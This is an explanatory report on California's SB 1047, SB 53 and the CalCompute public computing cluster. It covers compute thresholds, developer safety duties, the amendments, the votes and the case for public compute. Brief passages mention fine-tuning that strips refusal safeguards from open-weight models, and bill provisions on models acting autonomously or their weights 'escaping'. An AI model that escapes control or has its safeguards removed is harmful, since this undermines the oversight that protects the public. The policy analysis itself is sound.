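# SB 1047, SB 53 and CalCompute: California's attempt to regulate the largest AI models and share computing power in one law

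## Compute as something to restrict and something to share

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. It also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law with lighter duties and a plan for the cluster but no money to build it. In November 2026 his administration proposed much stricter limits on AI developers, along with a new way to pay for CalCompute.

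The safety duties and the cluster both concern compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. SB 1047 treated a very large amount of compute as a warning sign, but also recognized that most researchers and small firms had too little of it.

### Operations, chip-hours and weights

A large AI model is a huge set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it by running data, mostly text, through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, each a single addition or multiplication, that this takes. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The Californian debate repeatedly refers to 10^26 operations, a one with 26 zeros. Performing that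 many would take 10,000 A100s about a year at full speed.

Customers who rent chips pay by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A student who runs four chips for ten hours uses forty chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for the H100, the A100's successor, and acknowledged that this was optimistic. At that price, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 39 million chip-hours and costs about $70 million, while a run of 10^25 costs about $7 million. Neither figure includes salaries or computing outside the main run.

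Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts them in the hospital's style. In its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited OpenAI's guidance that its models begin to change their behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the main training run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Yet the improvements that developers make after the main run, including fine-tuning, can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold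 increase in training compute, which is a problem for any law that regulates models by counting operations.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, then run the model on their own machines and modify it. People in the 2024 debate often called such models "open source". The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the gap at several months. Open weights spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research, but they also let outsiders remove safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or resist misuse. Once the weights are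 public, the original developer cannot recall the copies.

### Why regulators count operations

Lawmakers who worry about catastrophic misuse, or about loss of control over AI systems, want to regulate only the few models that might cause such harm. They cannot measure a model's danger directly, especially not in advance. Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that training compute is the best available proxy.

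Much of the case for compute thresholds rests on timing. Before releasing a model, a developer knows how much compute it took, and can estimate the figure before training starts because runs of this size need a budget and a plan. A duty based on compute can therefore apply during training, for example by requiring tight security around the weights from the start, whereas test scores and user numbers come too late for that.

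Compute is also hard to hide and hard to game. The cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many its customer used and for how long, and can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. A developer might stay under a limit on a benchmark score without weakening the model much, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model, which is what the regulator wants.

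Compute is also linked to capability. Researchers have found that the more compute goes into a model, the lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. These regularities are known as scaling laws. A model with lower loss tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues aims of its own. Each of these links holds only roughly, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

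A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two opposing reasons. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so the threshold gradually stops covering models it once would have covered. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips also doubles about every two years, by the estimate Heim and Koessler use, so smaller firms become able to cross a threshold that only the largest firms could cross in 2024. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, warned in a 2024 critique that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler expect them to lose their usefulness more slowly and would update the number.

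The disagreement matters less if few duties depend on the number. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would require notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the test results would determine what else its developer must do. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full study of the site. By their reasoning, the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger on its own. Each of the California proposals can usefully be judged by this principle.

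California had two precedents to draw on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, report how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure.

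According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had taken about a tenth of 10^26 operations to train. The European threshold therefore fell within the range of models already on the market, while the American one was just above it. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would close a tenfold gap in about twenty months.

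The laws also differ on which computing counts toward a model's total. A recital of the EU Act, an explanatory passage that guides its interpretation, includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because downstream users fine-tune the same model repeatedly and a regulator could hardly re-measure every version.

### Who has compute and who does not

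The growth that worries regulators has also left most researchers behind. Allen and Taufer (2026) collect the figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, written for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that represents academic computer scientists. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, found none from a university. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the A100), and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four A100s would need about 2,500 years to perform 10^26 operations.

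Evidence from 2025 supports the same conclusion. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from the leading conferences on language AI, found that only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used had used nine or more. The median reported capacity was 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to four A100s by the figure above. Papers with authors from industry reported more. Only about half of that year's papers named both the chip and the number used, so these figures may not represent the rest.

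It is less clear how much this hurts research. The title of that study suggests that bigger machines do not necessarily produce better papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found only a modest link between an institution's number of GPUs and its citations, though the link was stronger for total processing power, where industry dominates the upper range. A university group can therefore do influential work on four chips, but it cannot train a model of the size that regulators worry about, and it will struggle to run large experiments on such a model.

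Public supercomputers narrow the gap in computing power for some researchers. Allen and Taufer note that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of the national shared systems between 2014 and 2023. They used roughly three quarters of the computing time, leaving the rest to smaller colleges.

Everyone else has to rent, and the rental market is concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the world's business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm Synergy in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their share at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, so they are only a rough guide to the market for AI chips. The businesses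 of selling compute and building models also increasingly overlap. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, and SpaceX have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers.

Facts like these led advocates of public computing to conclude that government should supply some compute itself. California's community colleges are thinking similarly and asking the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), and the University of California is considering something similar.

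### Both policies in one bill

The two policies seem to conflict. A compute threshold is based on the idea that very large amounts of computing power are dangerous enough to need supervision, but a public cluster is meant to give more people computing power. One of CalCompute's stated aims was to let outsiders take part in developing large-scale AI.

Restricting compute and sharing it may not conflict. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a handful of rich companies and is meant to spare the kind of people who would use a public cluster. The policies could even support each other, because someone outside the companies has to test their models, and testing takes chips. As the Assembly committee described SB 1047 in June 2024, the first objective it gave CalCompute's planners was to study the safe and secure deployment of large AI models. But the policies could also conflict. Researchers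 who cannot train large models depend on the ones that companies release with open weights. If safety duties made companies less willing to release them, researchers would have fewer models to run on a free cluster.

California has tried to restrict and share compute at the same time. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, from the online legislation archive AGORA, lists both the bill's duties for AI developers and the CalCompute cluster. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which combines disclosure duties with a consortium to plan CalCompute, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published a report recommending new AI safety laws. The recommendations listed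 in the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include mandatory standards, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The report also proposes a publicly owned CalCompute, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay their safety assessors, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

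These recommendations are not yet law. Newsom said on 1 December 2026 that four lawmakers had drafted bills from them. But a new legislature takes office on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session, in which new laws could take effect at once (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*).

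A California bill must pass committees and then a vote of the full membership in both the Senate and the Assembly, and if the second house amends it, the first must vote again. The governor can then sign or veto it, and the legislature can override a veto with two thirds of each house. Funding usually comes through the separate annual budget, which the governor proposes in January and revises in May, so a program can exist in law without money to run it. For example, StateScoop reports that the May 2026 budget review left out CalCompute.

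## What SB 1047 required of the developers of the largest models

SB 1047 changed a good deal between its introduction on 7 February 2024 and its final passage at the end of August. The version history of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists five rounds of amendments in the Senate and five in the Assembly, the first on 20 March and the last on 22 August. As a result, people who argued about the bill that summer were not always discussing the same version.

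SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Economic Security California Action's director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold large technology companies accountable. In the same release Wiener, who carried the bill, called it "light touch" and argued that it only wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do.

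### Which models the bill covered

The duties fell on the developers of "covered models". In the final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor, a newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Developers would make a reasonable estimate of the cost themselves. Because the test used market prices, a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by reporting a low internal cost.

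The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. Heim and Koessler assumed that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer could have used roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

As Wiener introduced it in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had no dollar threshold. It covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. As training methods improved, the second clause would have covered models trained with far less compute. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a bulletin from a firm that tracks state legislation, critics worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations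 and that the performance clause would cover smaller ones as well.

On 5 June Wiener deleted the performance clause and added the $100 million condition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, criticized the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He argued that the bill would have become stricter over time but would now become looser as compute got cheaper. He expected the dollar test to become stricter than the operations test within months. He also thought the change made it clear that the bill applied only to a handful of large companies.

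The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also gave the regulator the power to update the operations figure from 2027. The regulator could lower it as training improved, or raise it if models of 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless and not worth testing once much larger ones existed. It could not change the $100 million figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The committee acknowledged that if models of 10^26 operations proved dangerous after their cost had fallen below $100 million, only the legislature could bring them back under the law.

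#### Fine-tuned models

A safety law has to specify who is responsible when one company releases a model and another retrains it. The February text treated any modified copy as a "derivative" and left most duties with the original developer, but it did not define how much retraining turned a copy into a new model. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out this gap. Mowshowitz worried that a company releasing open weights might be held responsible for an unrelated model that someone else later trained on top of them.

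Under the first threshold, set by the June amendments, anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25% as much compute as its original training became responsible for the new version. The original developer had to give its customers enough information to calculate this percentage.

Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the ratio with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. This raised the threshold from 25% to 30% of the original compute for a model that had just passed 10^26 operations, but lowered it to 3% for a model of 10^27 operations, so responsibility for the larger model passed to the second company after much less retraining. The committee still doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining, because training on just a few examples can change a model's behavior. It therefore let the regulator revise this number as well.

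In August Wiener added a $10 million floor, so that anyone who spent less than that on compute for fine-tuning would have no duties. No agency could lower the floor. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as extra protection for open-source developers. He added that a person would become responsible only by doing the whole amount of fine-tuning alone, since an open model may already have had an unknown amount. At Heim and Koessler's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the floor would have made no difference at first. It would have mattered once prices fell by about half, or if the regulator had lowered the operations threshold.

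The final wording seems to contain a drafting error. The original developer was supposed to remain responsible for lightly fine-tuned copies, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". But the amendment applied the $10 million condition to that definition too. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

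#### Critical harms

The bill was aimed at what it called critical harms, which a covered model had to cause or "materially enable". The list had four entries:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
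- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Until June, the bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee thought this excluded too much. For example, the law might not cover a robot's stabbing spree, because its maker could as easily have used a knife. The final text instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon. The resulting harm would count because an ordinary person could not do this, even if the papers are public.

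### What a developer had to do

#### Before training

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with security that matched the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded groups. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded, although open-source developers had feared it would. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

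Before training a model, the developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the protections the developer would use to avoid creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how it would test for that risk, and when it would order a full shutdown. The tests had to account for what people might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it, connecting it to other tools or removing its safeguards. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

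The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol and had to review it every year. It also had to publish the protocol, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. California's attorney general could ask for the full version.

#### Before release

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

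SB 1047 prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also applied to a company's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation or compliance with the law. The bill did not define "unreasonable", which would have left its meaning to the courts.

Earlier versions required developers to "refrain from" releasing such models. After checking a dictionary, the Assembly committee decided that this phrase might only require a company to try its best, and replaced it with a flat ban. The final text's safety duties had one exception, which applied where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government.

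#### After release

Within 30 days of a covered model's first release, and every year afterward, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to estimate what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fall short. From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year to review the unredacted documents, check whether the company had met its duties, and examine its internal controls. The company had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

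Safety incidents had a much shorter deadline. A developer had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an incident or having good reason to believe one had happened. The bill covered a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft, leak or "escape" of the weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorized use of the model to cause a critical harm. The developer had to report these events only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, a limit that the February version did not have.

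Developers could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. Employees were protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the safety rules or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small for the bill to cover or the employer had broken no law. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on assessing these risks. Each developer also had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained a monthly update.

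### Checks on cloud customers

One set of duties applied to companies that rent out computing power and operate a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines on a fast network that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations a second. That is equivalent to about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. At full speed, a cluster of this size would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

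When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for. The operator then had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check each time the customer used that much computing power again. The February text had instead required operators to assess whether customers meant to "deploy" a covered model, which can take much less computing at a time than training. Operators also had to log the internet addresses from which customers managed their work, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models.

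Banks have long followed similar "know your customer" rules. Such rules suit operators of computing clusters, which already meter how much compute each customer uses. The fines for operators were small by the industry's standards: up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

### The main amendments and the complaints behind them

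#### The end of the exemption

The February bill required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which would exempt it from most of the bill's duties. To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be harmless. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

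In the text of 16 April, the California Legislature renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The June amendments softened the test. A developer no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but only to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, still called the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to decide on the exemption before training but could not know what a model could do until it had trained and tested it. However, a developer without the exemption could train under the full set of safeguards, test the finished model, and claim the exemption then.

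The Assembly committee agreed that the timing was confusing and abolished the exemption in June. The bill then required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks. The committee also reasoned that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. Mowshowitz had seen the exemption as a good safeguard against regulating harmless models, because a developer only had to point out that its model lagged behind the leaders. After June, that protection had to come from the $100 million threshold and the regulator's power to raise the operations figure.

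#### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until it was amended in August, the bill required the safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty, but companies remained uneasy. In July Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it could not support the bill without amendments. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the company asked him to respect that risk reduction was still evolving and to minimize "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". TechRepublic linked the August amendments to the company in its headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

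Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American injury law. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and no one can foresee every harm, so the law should ask whether a developer took the care a reasonable person would have taken. California already applied a version of this rule to everyone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cites the Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

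The final text also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A company that fell behind its industry would find it harder to show that it had been careful. Under the same amendments, a developer no longer had to name specific tests before training, only a testing procedure, and would record the actual tests before release.

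#### The end of the Frontier Model Division

The February bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' certifications, issue safety standards, publish anonymized incident reports and advise the attorney general on violations. The division could have charged developers fees to cover its costs. In June, the Assembly committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). By then the division was also going to adjust the compute thresholds and accredit auditors, so it could decide both whom the law covered and how strictly it applied. The committee therefore created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise it.

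Critics complained about the cost and size of a new bureaucracy, and in August Wiener removed the division from the bill. The amended bill gave GovOps three of the division's jobs, which were updating the thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. Developers would report to the attorney general instead. The bill kept the board and expanded it to nine members, and none of GovOps's regulations or guidance could take effect without the board's approval.

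The governor would appoint five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. One would come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The other three would be an expert in AI safety, one in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and one in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would choose two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the remaining two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

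The auditing requirements changed along with the regulator. The committee's June version would have required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The final text moved audits up to 2026 but dropped accreditation and the certificate, so an auditor could criticize a company but could not delay the release of its model. GovOps had until January 2027 to write the auditing rules, a year after the first audits were due.

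#### Narrower penalties before harm

The attorney general would enforce the bill through civil lawsuits. The February version allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, not counting labor, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The final version kept the percentages but applied them to the market cost of the training compute. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum fine was therefore about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

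Companies objected that the state could punish them before anything had gone wrong. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety, so failing to write a protocol would not by itself have led to one.

The February version of the bill let a judge order a company to stop or to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text dropped this condition and relied on California's ordinary law on injunctions, which, as Calvin noted, requires a threat of irreparable injury. It also no longer mentioned deletion or full shutdown as remedies. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability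 before continuing to sell the model.

In August, Wiener made two other changes in response to complaints. He replaced the certifications under penalty of perjury with ordinary signed statements, so the bill created no new crime, and removed a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices.

| | Introduced, 7 February | Assembly committee, June | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|
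| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | As in June |
| Fine-tuned models covered | No line | From 3 × 10^25 operations | From 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Exemption | Positive safety determination | None | None |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
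| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | GovOps and a nine-member board |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| Fines on developers | Possible without harm | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, before the June and August amendments. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Wiener's press releases from those two days give slightly different counts, probably because members can add or change a vote after the roll call. They report 49 to 15 in the Assembly and, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, 29 to 9 in the Senate.

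Votes against the bill in the Senate grew from one to nine over the summer, even though Wiener mostly softened it during that time. In the 80-member Assembly, 48 members voted for it, six short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

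## CalCompute and the campaign for a public option for AI

SB 1047's safety duties would have fallen on a handful of companies. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for people who could not afford the computing power those companies used. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, announced it in a press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), which opens with the cluster before turning to safety testing. The group and its allies came to call CalCompute a "public option", a government service offered alongside private ones for people who cannot afford the private services or are locked into them.

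### From building a cluster to planning one

The bill's February text required the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computing projects, to hire consultants to create CalCompute. The consultants had to include people from national laboratories and public universities, along with any relevant professional associations or private companies. The cluster's "primary focus" would be research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and "fostering equitable innovation". It would have its own staff to run the machines and train users. The text also called for a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, which seems to rule out renting capacity from a private cloud company.

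The consultants had to survey existing cloud companies and their prices, and work out how to choose projects, judge which uses were appropriate and reduce any harm that followed. They also had to assess what computing capacity California could call on in a security, health or natural disaster emergency, and whether the cluster would help the state keep its technology staff.

This plan lasted until the summer. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Wiener's promise to move the cluster from the Department of Technology to the state's university system. In August, according to the bill digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), he removed the consultants who were to create CalCompute and instead gave a consortium within GovOps the job of developing a framework for creating it.

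The consortium had to make "reasonable efforts" to establish CalCompute within the University of California "to the extent possible". The wording is probably soft because the state constitution leaves the university largely in charge of its own affairs. Calvin presented the plan as help for open-source developers and academics who lack large-scale computing.

Under the bill's final text, the consortium would have had 14 members. The head of GovOps would have chosen eight, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly three each. Members would have come from universities and national laboratories, labor organizations, public-interest groups, and state agencies, or served as technical experts. The final text no longer mentioned private companies, as the February version had. Startups, which Wiener named among the cluster's main users, therefore had no category of their own, though a founder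 might have qualified as an expert.

The final version also changed the cluster's purpose. CalCompute would advance AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by supporting research that benefits the public and by expanding access to computing. Safety research was no longer a stated focus. The consortium still had to recommend how to select users and projects, but it was no longer specifically instructed to plan for harm from their work. The final version added several labor provisions, including a request for ways to prioritize the existing public-sector workforce.

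The February text let the Department of Technology accept private donations for the cluster. In April the Future of Life Institute warned that the most likely donors were the companies the bill would regulate, and that relying on them could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who supervise it. The institute asked Wiener to limit donors' role and to prefer public funds. The final text still allowed donations, now to the University of California, and did not limit who could give, but it required the consortium to describe in detail any proposed partnership or contract with a technology company.

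### A cluster without a budget

SB 1047 included no funding for CalCompute. From February onward, the bill's CalCompute provisions were to take effect only after an appropriation in a budget act. If Newsom had signed the bill, the safety duties would have become law, but nobody would have had to convene the consortium until a budget act funded CalCompute.

Even with an appropriation, the first result would have been a report. GovOps would have had to send the legislature the consortium's framework by 1 January 2026, with an estimate of what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain and suggestions for how to pay for it. California's budget year starts on 1 July, so money from the next regular budget would have left the consortium six months to do the work. The legislature would then have had to find the money for the computers. No version of the bill specified the cluster's size, number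 of chips or budget, and the final version did not order any agency to build it.

Supporters described the bill more generously. When the Senate passed it in May, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action (2024) said it "will create CalCompute". According to the California State Senate's page for Wiener's February announcement, the bill "invests in the future of California’s AI industry" by establishing the cluster. Both statements described a hope, because the bill had made the cluster depend on later funding from the start.

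### A public price list

The early versions of SB 1047 also tried to make private computing power easier to get. The February text required developers that sold access to a covered model, and operators of computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule for that access. Prices could vary with quality and quantity, so large customers could still pay less per unit. Two customers who bought the same thing, however, would have paid the same price. The bill also prohibited both groups from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access.

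Only operators of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 320,000 A100s, would have had to publish their prices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis quotes the reasons for the rule. Economic Security California Action argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. It said they could give some competitors better terms than others because they also owned businesses that supplied or used these services. Wiener wanted smaller startups to have the same opportunities as larger players.

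As introduced, the rule had no exception for universities. By April, Wiener had added one that let cluster operators offer free, discounted or preferential access to public entities, academic institutions and people doing noncommercial research. The exception did not cover developers, so, read strictly, the bill would have let a cloud company give a university discounted computing power but barred a developer from offering the same university a special price on a covered model.

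The June text and a later summer version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* both kept the price list and the academic exception. Under the later version, failing to publish prices was unlawful, but the maximum fine depended on the cost of training a covered model, so it would have been hard to calculate for a cloud company that had never trained one.

Neither the price list nor the exception was in the bill that reached the governor. Calvin reported in August that Wiener had removed the uniform pricing requirement after startups and larger companies raised its "unintended consequences", which he did not specify. Judging by the wording, one may have been the loss of the free credits that cloud companies often give young startups to attract them as customers. The exception covered only public, academic and noncommercial users, so a rule written partly to help startups might have ended one of the ways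 they obtained computing power.

The final bill skips from section 22604 to section 22606, omitting the price rule in section 22605. Wiener did not replace that rule, so the final text did not regulate how private companies sold compute. The only remaining measure on access to compute was an unfunded plan for a public cluster.

### The argument for a public option

Natalie Foster made the fullest case for CalCompute after the veto in a January 2025 CalMatters commentary, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. Foster is president of the Economic Security Project, the national group behind Economic Security California Action. She describes computing power as the highway system of AI and argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate it. Startups and researchers need a great deal of compute to build advanced models, so whoever controls it can decide who takes part.

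The three companies held about two thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure market, according to Synergy, which supports the first step of the argument. The claim that they also controlled access to large models depends on counting their investments, because two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were separate companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic.

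The Senate Judiciary Committee used figures from the *Washington Post* to show how universities lagged behind industry. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. Industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academia three, whereas most of the breakthroughs of 2014 had come from universities. Nearly 70% of people with doctorates in AI went into private industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. Researchers told the newspaper that the imbalance pushed scholars to tailor their work to commercial uses. If so, a shortage of chips affects which questions researchers study as well as how fast they answer them.

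Foster proposes a publicly funded and publicly run computing network, open to entrepreneurs, researchers and government agencies. It would exist alongside private clouds and could put the needs of users and society first because it would not have to make a profit. When the bill was introduced, Olle similarly argued that developers who want AI to serve the public cannot rely on the business practices that corporations have used to gain power, and that a public cloud would guard against abuse of that power.

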